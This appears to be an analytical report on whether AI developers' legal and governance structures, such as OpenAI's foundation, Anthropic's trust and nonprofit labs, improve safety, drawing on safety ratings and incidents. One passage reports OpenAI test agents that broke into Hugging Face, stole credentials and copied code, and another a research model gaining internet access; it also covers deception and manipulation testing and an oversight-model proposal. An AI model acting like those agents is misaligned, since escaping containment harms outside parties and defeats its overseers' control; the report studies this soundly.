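The indicator on company structure has little effect on the overall scores, because it is one of four under governance, which is one of six headings. If reviewers weighted the four equally, moving a company from an F to an A on structure would add 4/24, or about 0.17 points, to its overall score. Reviewers could choose their own weights, so we can also drop the governance grades and average the other five. Using the published letter grades, which are rounded, Anthropic gets 2.46, OpenAI 2.12, Google DeepMind 2.00 and Meta 1.00. The order of the nine companies stays the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba tie.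 The public benefit corporations' lead over the three listed groups falls from 1.10 to 1.06 points.

Disclosure is a bigger problem. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Part of the reason may be that careful companies are more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's score directly. For example, Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but Google described its internal arrangements in the survey and scored 5.6 out of 10 for their quality, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. Z.ai skipped that part of the survey and scored zero, because the institute gives no points where it has no information. We therefore can't tell whether Z.ai has a bad policy, no policy or a decent one it hasn't disclosed.

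The institute says it can't verify most of what companies tell it. It keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the seven experts disagreed. The grading sheets name the companies, so a reviewer who already considers Anthropic more careful than the others may read its ambiguous documents more generously.

The index includes no charity such as Ai2 and no public project such as Apertus, because the institute chose companies mainly by the capability of their models. We can therefore use its scores only to compare kinds of company. Even among companies, we can't separate any effect of public benefit status from that of control by a charity or trust, because both public benefit corporations in the index are under such control. xAI had public benefit status without such control, but gave up that status before the institute published its first index.

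### Do other ratings agree?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked only at safety frameworks. Working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, they scored 12 published frameworks out of 100% against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), and xAI and the chip company NVIDIA (16% each). The other three scored lower, down to 8%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

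This is a better test of the country explanation than the AI Safety Index, because nine of the 12 developers are American. Anthropic and OpenAI average about 34%, and the other seven American companies about 17%. Founders' beliefs could still explain that gap, but wealth can't, since Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and NVIDIA could all afford to write a better document.

Anthropic and OpenAI also lead by more in risk governance than in risk analysis. In risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, they average 42%, compared with 18.5% for the other ten developers. Only Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for risk. In risk analysis, which includes setting the level of danger at which a company must act, they average 24.5%, compared with about 15% for the others, and Anthropic's score of 21% is no better than xAI's or Google DeepMind's. Developers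 with an unusual structure therefore seem to differ from the others more in their rules about who decides than in how precisely they define danger.

These scores rate promises, which companies can break or revise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without an accompanying safety report, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. After the evaluation, in February 2026, Anthropic weakened a pledge to pause. This was part of a wider retreat covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

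One of their results bears on the learning effect. A company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written on each criterion would score 54%, well above Anthropic's 34%. No single developer has all the best ideas, so each could learn from the others. Meta, for example, scored highest for describing how a model could lead to a catastrophe. But it isn't clear that these differences in practice arise from differences in form.

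Transparency ratings are less closely related to institutional form. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score was 41. IBM, an ordinary listed corporation, scored 95, the highest in the index's three years. Writer and AI21 Labs, smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, came second and third. Anthropic came fourth with 46, and OpenAI ranked below Google and Amazon. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

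The type of customer a company serves is a more convincing explanation than its legal form. On the results page of the Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that focus on business customers have about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. Model size probably matters too, because a company has less to lose by describing a small model than a frontier one. IBM, for example, reported spending about $10 million on one of its models. Wan and colleagues found that the developers thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it.

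Anthropic and OpenAI did better than Google and Meta on the criteria closest to safety. Each met 60% of the criteria on risks and 80% of those on measures to reduce them, compared with 20% and 40% for Google and 20% and 0% for Meta. IBM and AI21 Labs did as well or nearly as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company doesn't need a special institutional form to publish such information. OpenAI was not yet a public benefit corporation when the researchers collected their evidence, though a charity already controlled it.

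The index also gives a rough measure of how much cooperating with the researchers raises a company's score. After companies saw their provisional scores and had a chance to send corrections and point to further disclosures, the average score rose by almost 10 points out of 100. Among the six companies in all three editions, the top two in 2023, Meta and OpenAI, were the bottom two in 2025. The researchers changed many of their questions in between, but Meta's legal form stayed the same, so it can't explain Meta's fall.

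*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined products instead of companies. It covered 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or editing files with limited supervision. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had all eight, while the agents from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and the agent company Manus had one each. The most thorough reporting came from two public benefit corporations, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two very large ordinary corporations, Google and Microsoft, which suggests that size matters. However, the only three agents with documented results from outside testing came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

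The rankings agree moderately well. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no relationship. It is 0.9 for the five companies that appear in both the July 2026 AI Safety Index and the framework evaluation, because only Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. It is about 0.8 for the eight companies that the AI Safety Index shares with the transparency index. Anthropic leads the frontier developers in every comparison, xAI does badly wherever it appears, and OpenAI's position varies more.

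This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators to grade safety frameworks, and all four ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. Anthropic could lead all of them simply by being better at publishing. None of the four adequately covers charities or public research projects, and Wan and colleagues excluded both because they expected them to behave differently from for-profit companies. That difference would have been one of the most useful things to measure in judging whether institutional diversity improves safety.

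### How to isolate the effect of form

A better study would follow developers whose form changes and compare them with similar developers whose form stays the same. Economists call this difference-in-differences. In its simplest form,

effect = (changed developer after − before) − (other developers after − before)

The developer's country and founders usually stay the same through the change, so they don't contribute to the first difference. Subtracting the second difference removes the effect of anything that affects the whole industry, such as a new law or stricter graders.

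SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, between two editions of the AI Safety Index. xAI's score dropped by 0.52 between those editions, while the other seven companies in both dropped by 0.11 on average, so the estimated effect of the purchase is −0.41. But DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 without any such purchase. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The reviewers also gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the change of ownership.

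Between the two editions, companies' scores typically moved about a quarter of a point away from the average change. By a standard calculation, detecting an effect of a quarter of a point with reasonable confidence amid that much variation would take around ten changes of status in the same direction. Leading developers have changed status only a handful of times, and in quite different ways. xAI lost its benefit status in 2024, about six months before the first AI Safety Index, so there is no earlier score to compare with. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but its charity kept control, so only part of its form changed.

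Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*) offers a better opportunity. The July 2026 scores can serve as a baseline, and researchers can decide now what to measure afterwards, which would stop them from picking whichever result looks most striking. The listing would test the influence of new shareholders rather than of public benefit status. However, a public statement criticising the risks Anthropic was taking came out a day before the listing and had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. That criticism might also change the company's behaviour, which would make the listing's effect harder to isolate.

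The study should also use measures that don't depend on a company's cooperation. Researchers could record how many days pass between a model's release and the publication of its safety tests, or whether outside testers had access before release. They could also test the models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. If older models are still available, testers can put the same questions to models released before and after a company changed its institutional form. Where human graders are needed, researchers could remove company names from the documents.

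Even a careful version of this study would face two difficulties. First, companies rarely change form at random. Managers who have already decided to put growth first may convert the company for that reason, in which case safety would have declined anyway. Changes that outsiders force on a company are more informative. One example is OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep its charity in control after public opposition to its original plan. Second, developers can copy each other's precautions. If Google DeepMind adopts a precaution that Anthropic introduced because of its unusual structure, the gap between them narrows, and the study will underestimate how much Anthropic's form has improved safety.

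## Do legal protections for a safety mission hold under pressure?

A developer can easily keep a legal commitment to safety until caution becomes expensive, so the best evidence about such commitments comes from disputes, delays and accidents in which somebody had a reason to stop the company. OpenAI has had several such episodes. Anthropic's overseers have faced fewer public tests, and xAI gave up its only special legal protection after about 13 months.

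### The 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI was purely a charity until 2019, when it created a subsidiary company to raise money for computing power. OpenAI capped investors' earnings, and any profits above the cap would go to the charity. The charity kept control of the company's management, and on paper its board could block almost any decision. The charity also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people.

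On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back in the job four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critic's post, cites OpenAI's crisis as a warning that real power may not match the legal documents. That seems right, but the crisis was an unusual test of a safety mission. An independent review later found that the board had dismissed Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The board never asked employees to accept a sacrifice for safety, and some of them might have supported one.

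Replacing Altman was also unusually hard. The board could fire him, but it couldn't make researchers work for his successor, and without them it would have had little left to control. Overseers may find it easier to ask for another month of testing, because that demands much less of staff and investors than removing a popular founder does.

### What the charity kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the company from the charity almost entirely. It changed course in May 2025 after public opposition, and a revised restructuring took effect on 28 October. The table is based on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that had campaigned against the original plan.

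| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the charity control? | The company's management | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The charity | No provision | No separate right for the charity |
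| What is the charity's financial interest? | About 2% of the shares, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion in shares, by press reports | 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more |
| Must OpenAI stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it? | Yes | No provision | Yes, but the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

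The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. The most valuable is probably a rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. On other matters, such as lobbying, they may consider both.

The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, including replacements for any who are removed, but it shares the power to remove them. Shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders hold 74% of the votes, so about 90% of their shares would have to favour a removal that the foundation opposed. If later share sales cut the foundation's stake to 20%, that figure would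 fall to 83%.

Investors would therefore struggle to take over the board by voting. The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors became reckless, most of the people with the power to dismiss them would be those same directors. People who sit on both boards must also put the mission first as foundation directors and, outside safety matters, weigh shareholders' interests as company directors.

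The agreements partly address this. Directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, and the foundation had a year to find a second director who does not serve the company. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became a foundation director in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He can observe the company's board but not vote on it. Two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

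Even a director who served only the foundation would have some reason to want fast growth. The foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive further shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias decisions about releases. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals. But she says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

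### How OpenAI's oversight committee has used its powers

The foundation acts on safety mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. Ordinarily, a group of OpenAI employees assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can demand further precautions or halt the release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

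The committee has used this authority. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that he also said the committee's requests for information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee exercised its authority.

Kolter's testimony is unusually direct evidence that a nonprofit board has slowed a frontier developer's products, but he was describing his own committee. Outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter. The committee also existed before the restructuring, so we can't tell from the testimony whether the delays came before or after.

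The committee's role in OpenAI's most serious known incident is much less clear. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Employees had earlier chances to stop the tests. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing on 7 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models, or whether the committee had any say in these decisions. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation.

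The incident exposed a limit in the committee's power to halt a release. That power protects the public from a dangerous product, but these agents did their damage before release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded stricter testing conditions, but it would have needed to know about the problem in June rather than when a finished model came up for review.

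Overseeing the company takes people who can follow what it is doing from week to week. The committee is made up of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee the company. The foundation had made several hires for its grant-making but had no chief executive. Its agreements entitle it to reasonable staff and resources from the company, so it seems to have had stronger legal rights than it had the capacity to use.

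OpenAI did stop some work after the incident. In August it paused part of the training and testing of its next model, Astra, which it thought might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The framework did not yet specify safeguards for such a model, so OpenAI had to work them out when it already needed them. OpenAI said in November that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

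These pauses are evidence that OpenAI's managers will accept some delay after a serious scare. They are weaker evidence about the foundation, because a board's power to say no matters most when managers want to continue.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, while they accused it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside group that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

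Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, but the dispute matters for oversight either way, because a part-time committee depends on employees and outside testers to tell it about problems. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the committee has become less effective even though it has kept all its legal powers.

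### Anthropic's trust and founders

In an ordinary public benefit corporation, shareholders still elect the board, so directors who give up too much revenue could lose their seats. Anthropic's founders tried to solve this problem with a trust, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes as an addition to the standard form. If trustees with no money at stake choose most of the board, directors have less reason to fear investors.

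Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, shows that one special share gives the trust its power to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees then in office: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth trustee seat was empty.

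Another special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and on the directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more shares can't dilute those votes. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the public shareholders' votes. It lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The founders could sell or give away most of their ordinary shares and still control these votes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), the arrangement imitates one at the data company Palantir.

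Supporters can argue that this protects the mission in two ways. An investor who wanted Anthropic to cut its safety spending couldn't elect the board or buy enough votes to take over the company. The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which should weaken their financial motive to pursue growth above all else. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

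The same structure leaves the trust with less power over the founders than its four seats suggest. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of the four, the "designated" seat, and put it to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee.

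So if the founders and employees opposed the trustees, the trust could be sure of only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz (2026) therefore concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees might side with the trust, particularly if they joined Anthropic because of safety. But OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, and employees who own shares would lose money if a dispute damaged the company.

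The trust has also been slow to appoint a director, a power it clearly has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's study of the charter in force before the listing, notes that a director's resignation in May 2026 left one of the trust's seats vacant. The seat was still empty in late October. That left the board with three trust appointees and three other directors, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. For at least five months, the trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

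Trustees have little direct say over models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a senior safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes one exception. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because rivals' systems already create similar risks.

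This exception could matter a great deal, because every developer in a race can argue that somebody else will do it anyway. But Anthropic wrote the rule into its own policy, which it had already loosened in February 2026, rather than into its charter. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, could not tell from the prospectus who would make the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

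The trust has appointed directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who now sits on the board's safety and risk committee. Examples of the trust refusing something are much harder to find. Anthropic did hold back a model because of its hacking abilities, but its founders present that as the company's own decision. The lack of visible objections could mean that the trust agrees with careful managers or that it is too weak or deferential to oppose them, and outsiders cannot tell which.

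Critics and supporters also disagree about who the trustees should be. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but none of the four became known for work in that field. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and notes that the founders helped select the first trustees. A former central banker or national security adviser may be better than an AI researcher at standing up to powerful people, but would have to rely more on others to explain the dangers of AI.

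The founders' judgement is likely to matter more than the trust until their special share lapses. Once it does, the trust would probably be the most powerful single body at Anthropic. The board will also split at that point into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

### Pressure that votes can't block

Anthropic listed its shares at $83 each. Its founders don't have to worry that disappointed investors will replace them, and the money they raised should make it easier to be cautious. Sharma suggests that boards test whether they can afford caution by modelling a 90-day launch delay, including which computing bills would continue.

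A rough version of the test favours Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. If the bills were spread evenly over ten years, which they may well not be, about $20 billion would fall due every 90 days. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale alongside it. Anthropic would also keep earning money from its existing models while it delayed a new one. It could therefore survive a delay of several months, and in this respect the listing may have helped safety.

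Suppliers and partners have other ways to apply pressure. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could therefore lose access to cheap or timely finance. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and bought about $1 billion of shares, so a long slowdown could affect all three relationships.

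Competition is even harder to escape. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and the company does not intend to slow frontier development on its own. Directors who owe nothing to investors could still believe this and approve a risky release. They might even do it for the sake of the mission, reasoning that a careful company has to stay in front to have any influence. Legal protection from dismissal does not help them judge whether that reasoning is correct.

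### Who can enforce the promises

The two attorneys general are outside enforcers of OpenAI's promises. They can check whether the company keeps the 20 commitments and whether the foundation's directors do their duty to the public. Senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the foundation's rights, and pay for experts to help the attorneys general examine it.

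This makes it hard for OpenAI to abandon the structure quietly. It is less clear that two busy public offices can judge whether a model needed another month of testing. Some of the necessary facts are also not public. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", although the committee's authority depends on this. A document from September 2024 apparently defines the committee's powers, but OpenAI has not published it.

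One concession requires OpenAI to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. As of September 2026, eleven months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not published the first. Not For Private Gain called for it to cover when the committee had used its powers, who told the committee about safety incidents, and whether the foundation would keep its rights if OpenAI sold shares to the public. Anthropic has published a *2026 Public Benefit Report*, which ends with a commentary from the trust, and plans to issue one every year. Such reports would be most useful if they listed disagreements, since a board's approvals reveal little about its independence.

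OpenAI has also set itself a less demanding standard. In May 2026 it published a second safety framework to comply with California's AI law and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that the new document leaves out parts of the older one, including the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level of certain abilities. The older framework remains in force, but the penalties under the California law apply to violations of the newer one. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

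Anthropic was never a charity, so it didn't need attorneys general to approve a conversion. For years it kept the trust's governing agreement private, and critics reasonably asked whether hidden terms might let shareholders dissolve or override the trust. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus in October 2026, which partly addressed this concern. Outsiders can now read the terms, but few outsiders can sue over a breach.

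To enforce the agreement, shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, worth $1.4 trillion at the offer price. Even if only half of them counted towards the threshold, a qualifying stake would cost about $70 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' group have separate rights to enforce the agreement, so in practice the public depends on the trustees or the founders to defend the trustees' powers, even though those powers are meant to restrain the founders.

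### xAI's abandoned benefit status

Until xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, it had a public purpose but no trust or charity to protect it. Only shareholders can sue the directors of a benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. Elon Musk founded, led and controlled xAI, so he was the person best placed to enforce a purpose that would have restrained him.

No xAI director is widely known to have invoked the company's public benefit purpose to delay a model, so we can't say that the purpose failed under pressure. It may never have influenced a decision. xAI's history does show how easily a company can drop benefit status when nobody independent has to agree. OpenAI would have to notify two attorneys general before it weakened its foundation's rights, and Anthropic would need several parties to agree before it changed its structure.

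xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk holds most of the votes. A director who wanted to slow xAI down would have no special public purpose to cite and could lose their seat for trying. Musk himself could stop a release the same day, and investors could not outvote him. OpenAI's charity lacked that security in 2023. But if Musk decided to go ahead with a dangerous model, nobody else inside the company would have the legal power to stop him.

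## How do nonprofit, public and state-backed developers handle safety?

Several of the charities, public research projects and state laboratories that build AI publish safety research that companies rarely match, especially on training data. They build AI for reasons other than profit, which might lead them to take more care than companies do. But most build models far less capable than the leading companies', and nobody knows how these developers would behave with a frontier model.

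The table covers six of these developers, plus Mistral, a private company that people often group with them because the French government promotes it.

| Developer | Kind | Money and computing power | A large model it has released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | US charity | An Allen fund, the US National Science Foundation, Nvidia | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters (2025) |
| EleutherAI | US charity | Donated money and computing time | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion (2022) |
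| LawZero | Canadian nonprofit | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | Scientist AI, still in development |
| Apertus | Swiss public research project | Swiss taxpayers, national supercomputer | Apertus, 70 billion (2025) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese state-backed laboratory | Mainly government support | Intern-S1-Pro, 1 trillion (2026) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government institute | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon, 180 billion (2023) |
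| Mistral | French private company | Private investors, with a small stake for a state bank | Mistral Large 3, 675 billion (2025) |

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Their count is only a rough guide to capability, because designs differ. Intern-S1-Pro, for example, uses 22 billion of its trillion parameters at a time.

### Open models and training records

Ai2 describes its purpose as AI research for the common good. A typical open-weight release contains only the finished model, but Ai2 also publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so outsiders can investigate where a behaviour came from. Its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. No outsider could build such a tool for Claude or ChatGPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their training data private.

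In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) won $152 million over five years to build open models for science. Jon Peddie Research puts the National Science Foundation's share at $75 million and Nvidia's at $77 million, some of it in infrastructure. GeekWire described the award as a way for Ai2 to widen its support beyond Paul Allen's estate.

Even so, companies spend far more, which makes it hard for Ai2 to keep ambitious researchers. Its former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, wanted to work on the largest models and went to Microsoft. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team* (Bishop, 2026) reports at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Ai2 still works on Olmo, and in October it released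 new open software for training large models.

EleutherAI is much smaller. Volunteers started it in an online chat group in 2020, hoping to build an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3, and turned it into a nonprofit in 2023. Its models are years behind the frontier, but researchers use them because their training records are so complete. For its Pythia project, EleutherAI trained 16 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on public text in a fixed order and saved 154 versions of each during training. Researchers can compare these versions to see roughly when a model memorised a particular passage.

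EleutherAI also helped run one of the more encouraging experiments on making open models safer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), its researchers and the UK AI Security Institute removed text related to biological weapons from the data used to train models of 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to undo the protection by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text like that they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards only after training, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool.

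### LawZero's non-agentic AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Its stated aim is "prioritising safety over commercial imperatives" (Euronews, 2025). By February 2026 it had plans to grow to more than 200 staff, according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026).

Canada and Germany announced joint funding for LawZero in September. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing power in Canada. LawZero (2026) says the funding is at most C$300 million.

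Bengio wants to build an AI, called Scientist AI, that predicts what is true or what will happen without having goals of its own. Other developers could use it to check the actions their AI agents propose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety.

The first step is to relabel the training text. If a web page claims that a drug is safe, the system records that a certain page made this claim on a certain date, and doesn't treat the claim itself as a fact. Bengio and colleagues hope that the model will then treat people's goals and lies as things to explain, and won't imitate them. Next, a model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all the data. Its training never rewards it for what happens after someone acts on an answer. Finally,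 separate software that people can inspect decides whether to release each answer. It withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm if answered) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a limit that the system's designers choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering a question carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm and that withholding the answer carries a 1 in 10,000 chance. The difference is about 2.3, so a system with α set at 1 would withhold the answer.

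Bengio and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a disaster despite the final check, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors would do this and that nothing in the training favours those few.

The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse an honest system, and somebody could still build an agent around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues say what the relabelling step must achieve but don't give a finished method for it. So far, LawZero has contributed a serious research proposal, but nobody has shown that it works for frontier models.

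### Public and state laboratories

The Apertus team set out to build a multilingual model that complies with Swiss and European law. It trained the model on Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer, using text in more than 1,000 languages. It excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages it had collected before they opted out. Because the team documented its data, outsiders can check whether it followed this rule.

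Apertus was well behind the frontier when it appeared in September 2025. A common rule of thumb for the computation used in training is

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Most estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 above that threshold in early 2023. The Apertus team has focused its safety work on lawful data and the model's ordinary behaviour. That is sensible for a model of this size, but it shows little about how a public project would manage a more dangerous one.

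Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government has backed since its launch in 2020, is closer to the frontier. Its model Intern-S1-Pro specialises in science. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Intern-S1-Pro* that the model scored 55.5 on a test of scientific reasoning, compared with 14.7 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 13.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On a general programming test it scored 74.3, below GPT-5.2's 87.7. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

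The laboratory has published more on extreme risks than most companies have. It wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework defines "red lines", which are outcomes no developer should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. A developer whose model passes a yellow line should strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and one whose model passes a red line should suspend development, deployment or both.

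In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological weapons and deception. No model crossed a red line, though most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated this work with 13 newer models and tested some defences. One training method reduced by up to 62% how far models could shift each other's opinions. Simple safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against learning bad habits from their own past experience.

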